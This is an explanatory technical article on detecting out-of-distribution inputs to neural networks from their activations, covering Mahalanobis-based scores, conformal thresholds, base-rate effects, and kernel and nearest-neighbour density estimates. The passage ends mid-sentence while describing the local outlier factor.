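# Detecting abnormal inputs to neural networks with dictionary learning and density estimation

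## What counts as an abnormal input and how a detector is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. It is needed because a neural network produces an answer for any input of the right format. An image classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and add that the wrong label can come with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. Larger classifiers have the same weakness. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) gave nature photographs to a classifier with a thousand categories, none of which fitted, and it labeled one group of the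 photographs "plantpot".

Some detectors use a neural network's internal activations. The network computes its output in stages called layers, and an activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes from the numbers it receives for a given input. In a language model, which splits text into word fragments called tokens, each layer computes one activation per token. The detector records activations on inputs that its builder accepts as normal, fits a model to them, and raises an alarm when a new activation fits that model badly. The model can be a density estimator, which assigns a probability density to every possible activation, or a dictionary, which is a learned set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them closely approximates any normal activation.

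A density model trained on raw inputs can assign higher density to abnormal inputs than to normal ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher density than its own training images (2.39 versus 3.39 bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher density). Two other kinds of generative model also assigned the house numbers a higher density. The researchers traced the effect partly to the variance of the data, which doesn't reliably indicate what an image shows.

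Activations in the later layers carry less of this surface detail. Two photographs of the same dog in different light differ in nearly every pixel, but a good classifier computes similar late activations for both. The same is largely true of text, where two sentences with the same meaning may share almost no words. Late activations are also shorter than the input. A 224-by-224-pixel color photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, while the last activation before the output of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048.

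A drawback of using activations is that they hold only what the network learned to compute. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on cars and trucks need not learn features that distinguish dogs from either. If it doesn't, no detector can recover that difference from the activations.

### New subjects, new appearances

The reference set consists of the inputs that a detector's builder treats as normal. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of "different" in earlier work, so they proposed that nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution must lie in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. For example, pictures of cars meet this condition when the reference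 set contains labeled pictures of animals.

In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network has no label for, like the airplane given to the cat-dog classifier. In a covariate shift, the network has the right label, but the input looks different from the training data, such as a blurred photo or a cartoon of a dog.

Researchers differ on whether a detector should flag a change in appearance. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the correct answer is still "dog", and in one of their settings flagging it lowers a detector's score. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) count blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs as OOD in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so missing them lowers the score. Anyone comparing results across papers first has to check how each paper classifies such inputs.

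How well abnormal inputs separate from clean ones also depends on the layer. In a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted photographs largely overlapped with clean ones in the final layer but separated from them in earlier layers. Drawings and other artistic renderings of familiar objects, which change the appearance but not the subject, stood out best in the final layer. Close-ups of textures, which change the subject, stood out in earlier layers. These experiments therefore do not support a rule that early layers always show changes of appearance and late layers changes of subject.

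Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how close they are to normal ones. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, photographed in much the same way, while far-OOD images show handwritten digits or textures. This closeness also affects whether a detector can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that an algorithm can learn detection from normal examples alone if a gap of at least some fixed width always separates normal inputs from abnormal ones. If the two sets do not overlap but can be arbitrarily close, no algorithm can do this in general.

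An abnormal input can be harmless, as with a cartoon dog. A rare but real dog breed may also lie in a sparse part of the training distribution even though no shift has occurred. Normal inputs can still be unsafe. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested mislabels about 24% of ordinary test images, and a request for help with a crime can read much like thousands of innocent requests. Whether the processing inside a language model looks unusual in such a case is a separate question.

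### From a reference set to an alarm

The use of density estimation to detect abnormal inputs predates deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would remain reliable in routine industrial use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) restate the method in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The detector estimates the density of the training inputs and accepts a new input only if the density there exceeds a threshold, chosen for instance so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability. They argue that density can mislead even when the estimate is perfect.

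Novelty in this sense differs from uncertainty about an input's class. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, also describes a "reject option", under which a system declines to classify an input when its highest class probability is low. This would reject a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, but not a picture of an airplane that the network labels "dog" with 99% confidence.

Current detectors of the activation-based family mostly share one sequence of steps:

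1. Run the reference set through the network and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Fit a density estimator or a dictionary to them.
3. Convert the fit into an anomaly score, one number per input, higher when the input looks less normal. With a density estimator this can be the negative logarithm of the density. With a dictionary it can be the reconstruction error, the distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy.
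4. Score a second batch of normal inputs, kept out of the fitting, and set a threshold near the top of those scores.
5. Raise an alarm for any new input that scores above the threshold.

The batch in step 4 has to be separate from the reference set because a model usually fits the inputs it was built on better than new ones. A threshold computed from the reference set would be too low, so false alarms would exceed the intended rate.

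Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from scores, gives an exact rule for the threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the rule for N held-out scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 held-out inputs and a rate of 1%, that is the 990th smallest score. If a new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, the only places above the threshold. This holds even if the density estimate is poor, as long as the held-out inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

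The guarantee limits only false alarms on normal inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that how many abnormal inputs the detector catches depends on the score. A detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the 1% limit, but it would catch only 1% of the abnormal inputs.

It also holds only on average over possible held-out batches. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, showed this with about 530,000 spare house-number images. They split the images into 53 batches of 10,000, used each batch in turn to aim for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The results scattered around 10% as theory predicts, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and N + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (N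 + 1)α rounded down. With batches that large, the scatter is only about 0.3 percentage points. With 999 inputs and a target of 1%, the same formula puts the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the OpenOOD benchmark

Researchers compare detectors by running each one on a mixture of normal and abnormal inputs and measuring how well its scores separate the two. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less representative of practice, where a detector needs a threshold to decide which inputs to flag.

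FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Karmacharya and colleagues use this definition. OpenOOD v1.5 defines the similar-looking "FPR@95" as the share of normal images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the abnormal ones, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

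Many recent results on images come from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Its largest standard test treats ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, as normal. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 other ImageNet photographs as the normal test images and five OOD collections as the abnormal ones, and keep 5,000 more ImageNet photographs for tuning. With 1,000 normal categories, it is hard to judge by meaning which OOD collections are near the normal data, so they sorted the collections by how poorly existing detectors performed on them.

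Such collections are hard to build because ImageNet's categories cover so much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the most common OOD collections and found many that showed an ImageNet object, such as a zebra filed under "striped". So they built NINCO and checked every image in it by hand. The last column below gives their counts.

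| Collection | Group | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 5,879 images in 64 categories | none, after inspection |
| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 images of 110 plant species | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,640 images of 47 patterns | 25.6% (20.0% in a trimmed version) |
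| OpenImage-O | far | general photographs that human labelers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors that leave a trained ResNet-50 unchanged, and the best average AUROC was 78% on the near collections and 96% on the far ones. Karmacharya and colleagues still found a gap in 2026 when they compared eight detectors on a vision transformer. The best detector reached an AUROC of 97% on iNaturalist and 73% on SSB-hard. The gap was wider in FPR95, where the lowest value was 12% on iNaturalist and 84% on SSB-hard, so even the best detector missed about five in six SSB-hard images.

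Part of that failure is due to flaws in the test. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images really show ImageNet objects, and those images score like any other ImageNet photograph, a flawless detector would get an AUROC of about 79%. A score of 73% would then be much closer to the maximum than it appears. The contamination also penalizes strong networks in particular. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a flying fox that has oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet category, so a better classifier recognizes them, and its confident answer counts as an error.

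### When abnormal inputs are rare

Benchmarks mix normal and abnormal inputs in comparable numbers, but abnormal inputs may be very rare in deployment. Most alarms are then false, even if the detector flags only a small fraction of normal inputs.

In a stream of one million inputs, 100 of them abnormal, a detector that catches 80% of the abnormal inputs and flags 1% of the normal ones raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. A person who investigates every alarm would find an abnormal input about once in 126 tries, even though this detector would be excellent on ImageNet. The FPR95 threshold, which flags 5% of normal inputs, would raise about 50,000 false alarms.

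In general, if a share π of the inputs is abnormal, the detector catches a share d of those, and it flags a share f of the normal ones, then the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising d hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 abnormal inputs would lift the share of true alarms only from 0.8% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be true, f has to fall to 80 / 999,900, or about 0.008%, which is 1/125 of its earlier value. This assumes the detector still catches 80 abnormal inputs at the stricter threshold, but it would normally catch fewer.

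The same problem arose earlier in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intruders. Even if a detector flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 normal records, a third of its alarms would be false. He doubted that real systems could reach such a low false alarm rate while still catching most intrusions, and expected that a security officer who kept seeing false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

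A threshold this strict is also hard to set. By the rank rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.008% requires at least 12,499 held-out normal inputs. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one odd image can move it a long way. The true false-alarm rate would then vary from batch to batch by about as much as its average. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise gives a guarantee for a particular batch only if that batch is large enough. By the Beta formula, reducing the variation to a tenth of the average would take about 1.25 million held-out normal inputs. OpenOOD's ImageNet test has 45,000, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.008% would flag three or four of them.

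## Fitting a Gaussian to a network's activations

The simplest density estimator for activations is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has two parameters. The mean μ is the average activation, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. For activations with d coordinates, the procedure is:

1. Average the reference activations to get μ.
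2. Subtract μ from each reference activation, multiply each difference by its own transpose to get a d-by-d matrix, and average these matrices to get Σ.
3. Invert Σ.
4. For a new activation z, compute D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. It comes straight from the Gaussian density, whose logarithm is

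log p(z) = −½ D² − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π.

The last two terms are the same for every input, so a larger D² always means a lower density. A detector can therefore use D² as its anomaly score.

Suppose d is 2, the mean is (0, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away. But for (3, 0), D² is 9/4 = 2.25, so D is 1.5, while for (0, 1.5), D² is 2.25/0.25 = 9, so D is 3. The Gaussian density is about 29 times as high at (3, 0) as at (0, 1.5), so a detector would flag (0, 1.5) before (3, 0).

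When the coordinates are correlated, the same calculation works after a rotation. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the reference activations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. If aᵢ is the component of z − μ along direction i, then

D² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d.

Each term averages 1 over the reference set, so a typical normal input has a D² of about d.

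Dividing by λᵢ makes the score very sensitive to directions in which normal activations hardly vary. *ReMaD* (2026) treats the lowest-variance directions as noise and keeps only those with the most variance. But discarding low-variance directions can make detection worse. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) computed the distance using only subsets of the directions and found that one vision transformer detected OOD images best with mainly low-variance directions. Other networks needed only a few high-variance directions.

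### A separate mean for each class

Training a classifier moves the activations of each class into a separate cluster. A single Gaussian fits these clusters badly because its density is highest at the overall mean, which may lie in an empty region between them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) gave each class its own mean μ_c but used one covariance for all classes. They estimated this covariance by subtracting from each training activation the mean of its class and pooling the differences. The anomaly score is the smallest D² from the new activation to any class mean.

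They justified the Gaussian assumption by a link to softmax, the function with which most classifiers convert the last activation into class probabilities. The squared distance to class c expands to

D_c² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in z, which gives the form of a softmax classifier. This match makes the Gaussian model plausible but doesn't prove it, because other distributions lead to the same form.

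The expansion also shows why the distance can catch inputs that the class probabilities miss. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z grows as an activation moves away from the origin in any direction, but the class probabilities don't depend on it.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Scoring by the classifier's highest class probability gave an AUROC of 89.9%, and scoring by the Mahalanobis distance gave 93.9%. They then added two steps. The first changes each input image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which separated normal and abnormal images better in their tests. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers. Together, these steps raised the AUROC to 99.1% and lowered FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%.

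That last result relied on 1,000 house-number images to choose the weights and other settings, but someone building a detector normally has no such examples. Tuning on deliberately perturbed CIFAR-10 images instead gave an FPR95 of 24.2%. Most later work drops the extra steps and computes the distance only from the last activation before the output.

### Subtracting a background distance

The distance does much worse on near-OOD inputs than on inputs like house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD collection. The distance had an AUROC of 75.0%. They split D² into its terms, one for each eigenvector, and found that the OOD images had clearly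 larger terms in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions, normal and OOD images had similar terms on average, but these terms made up a large part of the sum, and their random variation hid much of the difference.

Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training activations without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. If D₀² is the squared distance under this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance to class c is

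D_c² − D₀².

The anomaly score is again the smallest value over all classes. Apart from constants and a factor of two, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the background Gaussian fits the activation than the best-fitting class's Gaussian does.

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are almost identical, so subtracting the background term nearly cancels the class term. In a direction that separates the classes, the background variance is much larger because it includes the gaps between class means, so the background term is small and subtracting it leaves most of the class term. The subtraction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 81.1%. In simulated data where only one coordinate distinguished normal from abnormal points, it raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

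The gain depends on how the network was trained. For a vision transformer pretrained on a large, general set of images, the relative distance raised the AUROC on the same task from 67.2% to 79.9%. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to cancel.

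The plain distance can also get worse at detecting abnormal inputs while the classifier improves. In a network that classified DNA sequences, accuracy on new sequences rose from 82% to 86% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy, to 69%.

### Too few samples for a covariance

A shared covariance assumes that every class varies in the same way. Giving each class its own covariance would remove that assumption, but it takes far more data. A covariance matrix estimated from n activations has a rank of at most n − 1, so it can record variation in at most n − 1 directions. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs per class, fewer than the 2,048 coordinates of ResNet-50's last activation. Each class covariance would therefore have zero variance in at least 700 directions.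 Such a matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse, and computing D² would require dividing by zero.

One workaround is the pseudoinverse, which leaves out the zero-variance directions, so the detector misses any deviation along them. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much this worsens detection in a system that sorts users' requests by intent. They trained a language model with 768-coordinate activations on five examples of each intent. The AUROC was 85.0% when they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, and 98.9% when they kept that network but used about 30,000 examples for the estimate. So the activations did separate normal from abnormal requests, and the poor covariance estimate caused the lower score. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples,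 although a 768-by-768 covariance estimated from 400 examples is still singular.

Shrinkage repairs the estimate without more data. It replaces Σ with

(1 − α)Σ + αvI,

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average of the eigenvalues of Σ, and α is a number between 0 and 1. This moves each eigenvalue toward the average. With α = 0.1 and v = 1, a variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and a variance of 5 becomes 4.6. The matrix now has an inverse, and a deviation in a direction that the samples missed raises the score by a finite amount. At α = 1 the Mahalanobis distance becomes the ordinary distance, apart from a constant factor.

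Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 and also tried the Ledoit-Wolf method, which computes α from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. The two performed almost identically. Shrinkage with the fixed α raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9% with 15 examples (five for each of three intents), but made no difference with 1,500.

Even in a large sample, a few extreme activations can distort the estimated covariance matrix by inflating the variance in their direction. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the matrix for each new input.

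### Rescaling activations to unit length

Even with more than a million training images, the plain Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. Müller and Hein (2025, *Mahalanobis++*) traced much of this variation to the lengths (Euclidean norms) of the activations.

The class-conditional detector assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. If the first assumption holds and the activations have many dimensions, nearly all activations of a class should have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations largely average out. Müller and Hein proved a bound on how much the lengths can vary and compared the prediction with the training activations of SwinV2-B, an accurate image classifier whose last activation has 1,024 coordinates. The lengths varied much more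 than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within classes and from one class to another.

SwinV2-B also violated the second assumption. The deviation of each class's variance from the shared variance, averaged over all directions, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the plain distance works well.

As a result, the score partly measured the length of the activations. Shorter activations got smaller distances whether or not the images were normal, so the detector accepted many OOD images with short activations. It caught more OOD images when Müller and Hein lengthened the images' activations, and fewer when they shortened them. This also explains some failures on easy images such as a plain black square, because an image with so little variation often produces weak activations throughout the network. On SwinV2-B, the plain distance failed 10 of 17 tests with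 synthetic images of this kind, meaning that the detector accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those tests.

The repair, which they call Mahalanobis++, is to divide each activation by its length before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖.

Rescaling each activation to length 1 makes the score depend only on the activation's direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The detector estimates the class means and the shared covariance from the rescaled training activations, and it rescales every new activation in the same way. Points that all have length 1 can't follow a Gaussian exactly, but in SwinV2-B they came closer to one than the raw activations did, and the mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, false alarms came from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with rescaling, up from 634 without it.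 SwinV2-B passed all 17 synthetic tests after rescaling.

Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet classifiers and the five OpenOOD collections. Rescaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved detection for 41 of the networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a recipe called "augreg". The transformers' activation lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts, so rescaling had little to correct and may have removed some useful information. On the base-size transformer, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

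### The same detector on seven networks

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested all these versions on seven ImageNet classifiers with the OpenOOD collections, and the results depended a lot on the network. Each cell below gives the average AUROC, in percent, on near-OOD images and then on far-OOD images.

| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
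| ResNet-18 | 50.8 / 49.9 | 71.8 / 77.3 | 70.9 / 92.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.4 / 74.1 | 76.7 / 86.2 | 74.7 / 95.1 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 57.5 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 90.2 | 77.8 / 95.4 |
| Swin-T | 75.2 / 91.5 | 78.2 / 92.3 | 78.9 / 93.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0 / 92.7 | 80.0 / 92.6 | 79.9 / 93.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 79.3 / 91.8 | 80.1 / 91.9 | 81.0 / 93.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 79.6 / 92.9 | 80.9 / 92.7 | 81.5 / 93.8 |

The plain distance is a good detector on ViT-B/16 but a poor one on ResNet-50, where its AUROC on the SSB-hard collection was 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. On ResNet-18, its AUROC for iNaturalist's plant photographs was 37.5%, meaning it usually scored a plant photograph as more normal than an ImageNet photograph. Rescaling raised that AUROC to 90.3%.

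A network's design doesn't determine how well the plain distance works or whether rescaling helps. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network like the ResNets, and the plain distance works well on it. Rescaling can also help one network and hurt another with the same design. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, rescaling cut the average FPR95 over the five collections from 71.9% to 39.9%. The ResNet-50 that was an exception for Müller and Hein has the same layers but different trained weights, and rescaling raised its FPR95 on the same five collections from 49.5% to 52.0%. On a third ResNet-50, also from their study but trained with another method, rescaling cut FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%.

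On ResNet-50, the relative distance is slightly better than Mahalanobis++ at near-OOD detection and much worse at far-OOD detection. This is probably because subtracting the background distance removes evidence that an image is abnormal as well as noise. If an image is unusual only in directions that don't separate the classes, its class distance and background distance rise together, and the difference stays small. Close-ups of textures may be such images. On the Textures collection, subtracting a background distance from Mahalanobis++ lowered its AUROC with ResNet-50 from 98.3% to 81.2%.

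On ResNet-50, the best Gaussian score detected near-OOD images only slightly better than the classifier's highest class probability, which requires no fitting (AUROC of 76.7% against 76.0%). The gap was larger on ViT-B/16, at about 80% against 73.5%. The Gaussian has a clear advantage on far-OOD images, where Mahalanobis++ beat the highest class probability by 7 to 10 points on both networks.

Giving each class its own covariance doesn't change the results much. Shin and Kim estimated a full covariance for each class with the Ledoit-Wolf method and added the resulting distance, at half weight, to the Mahalanobis++ score. This raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the three networks they tested. They got larger gains by using class covariances in a few directions chosen with a dictionary. Another option is to replace the single Gaussian per class with a mixture of Gaussians or a more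 flexible density model.

The distance can also fail on one type of change while working on others. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested it on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The distance detected resampled recordings and shuffled channels better than scores based on the network's predictions did. But when a filter removed the slow waves, its AUROC fell below chance, with values of 32% and 25% at a cutoff of 4 hertz.

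Janiak and colleagues found that a network's classification accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well the Mahalanobis distance will detect OOD inputs. Two properties of the normal activations were better predictors: the number of directions in which activations vary within a small neighborhood, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Across the networks they studied, detection tended to be better when the product of the two was lower. They also replaced the division by ‖z‖ with a division by ‖z‖^β, so that β = 0 gives the plain distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β differed between networks. Using the same product to choose β, which requires no OOD examples, usually gave better detection than fixing it at 0 or 1.

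## Kernel, neighbour, flow and diffusion estimates of density

Activations often lack a Gaussian's symmetry about the mean. Many convolutional networks replace negative numbers with zero before computing the last activation, so none of its coordinates can be negative. A Gaussian fitted to such activations still gives negative values some density. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard test of normality on the activations of each class and rejected the Gaussian model at the 5% level. More flexible estimators can follow skewed, curved or clumped data, but they must learn the extra detail from the same reference set.

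### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture adds up K Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance:

p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K).

N(z; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density at z, and the weights π are positive and sum to 1. The fitting procedure usually alternates between computing the probability that each component produced each reference activation and re-estimating every component from all the activations, weighted by those probabilities. The detector stores only the weights, means and covariances. For a new activation, it computes the K Gaussian densities, takes their sum weighted by π, and uses the negative logarithm of that sum as the anomaly score.

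The class-conditional detector of Lee and colleagues is close to a mixture with one component per class, except that all components share a covariance and only the nearest one determines the score. A full mixture needs no labels and can split a class into several clusters, but it has far more parameters to estimate. With 512 coordinates, one covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, so 30 components have almost 4 million, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

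One way to save parameters in a Gaussian model is to keep the variance of each coordinate and set the covariances to zero. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a mixture of 30 such Gaussians to the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The mixture's AUROC on near-OOD images was 62.9%, compared with 69.2% for a single Gaussian with the same restriction. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses class labels and full covariances, reached 89.8% on the same network. Ignoring the correlations between coordinates probably hurt detection more than the extra components helped.

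### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every reference activation and averages them. With Gaussian kernels and n reference activations z₁ to zₙ of d coordinates each,

p(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²).

The detector stores all n activations and the bandwidth h, which sets the width of each kernel. It computes n distances for each new input.

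The bandwidth h strongly affects the estimate. Suppose the reference set is the two numbers 0 and 1. With h = 0.1, the estimated density at 0.5 is more than 100,000 times lower than at 0. With h = 1, it is about 10% higher than at 0. A common way to choose h is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out normal activations the highest density.

With many coordinates and a narrow kernel, the nearest reference activation can dominate the sum. If h is 0.5 and the squared distance to the second-nearest activation is only 5 larger than to the nearest, the second-nearest activation's term is about 22,000 times smaller. The score then depends almost entirely on the distance to one reference activation, which may be atypical.

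Kernel density estimation was the weakest method in the tests by Järve and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 51% and 61% on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as normal data.

### How much data a kernel estimate needs

The error of a kernel estimate depends on the kernel width h. Wide kernels blur the density, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴ if the density is smooth. Narrow kernels average over few of the n reference activations, which adds variance proportional to 1/(nhᵈ) in d dimensions. The mean squared error is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and it is then proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving it therefore requires 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data.

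| Dimensions | Growth in the reference set needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 50 | about 12,000 times |
| 100 | about 67 million times |
| 768 | 2¹⁹³ times, or about 10⁵⁸ |

The last row uses the size of the final activation in ViT-B/16, and no dataset could grow by the factor in that row. In a review of machine learning for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025, *Machine Learning*) warn that kernel methods often fail in very high dimensions.

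Defenders of density estimation reply that activations with 768 coordinates don't vary freely in 768 directions. If they lie close to a curved surface with 10 dimensions, an estimate made along that surface improves at the rate for d = 10. Some indirect support comes from Duarte and colleagues, who note that in many datasets far fewer than d directions capture about 90% of the variance. Janiak and colleagues also found that the number of directions in which nearby activations vary helped predict how well detection works.

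Neither observation shows that the effective dimension is near 10, and a kernel estimate is still hopeless in 100 dimensions. Directions with little variance also can't be ignored, because they can be the most useful for detection. A better defense is that a detector only has to rank abnormal inputs below normal ones, which a crude density estimate can sometimes do.

### Distance to the nearest neighbors

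The detector of Sun and colleagues relies on such a crude estimate. It rescales every activation to length 1, stores the reference activations, and computes the distance from a new activation z to each of them. The anomaly score is the distance to the k-th nearest,

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

This is a density estimate in disguise. The ball around z that reaches its k-th neighbor contains a share k/n of the reference set, and dividing that share by the volume gives

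p(z) ≈ k / (n c r_k(z)^(d−1)),

where c is a constant and the exponent is d − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. With 2,048 coordinates, a 1% decrease in r_k raises this estimate almost a billionfold, so its actual value means little. The ranking is still usable, because a larger r_k always means a lower estimate.

The method also works with a much smaller reference set. On a ResNet-50, keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet training activations and lowering k from 1,000 to 10 barely changed the average FPR95 (54.3%, compared with 54.7% with the full set). In both cases the ball contains about one in a thousand of the stored activations, so the detector measures density at the same coarse scale.

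Rescaling activations to unit length matters far more. On a ResNet-50 trained to place images of the same class close together, it lowered FPR95 from about 99% to 38%. Before rescaling, normal images tended to have longer activations than OOD images, which put them farther from one another and made them look isolated.

On the ordinary ResNet-50, the neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 84.4%, against 55.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein later showed that the rescaling also helps the Mahalanobis distance on most networks, so it probably explains part of that gap. The energy score, which uses only the classifier's outputs and no reference set, reached 86.2%.

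A single threshold on r_k can be unfair when some clusters are tighter than others. If it is loose enough for a spread-out class, it also accepts abnormal inputs well outside a compact one. The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, corrects for this by comparing each point with its own neighbors. It first defines a distance that never falls below the neighbor's own k-th-neighbor distance,

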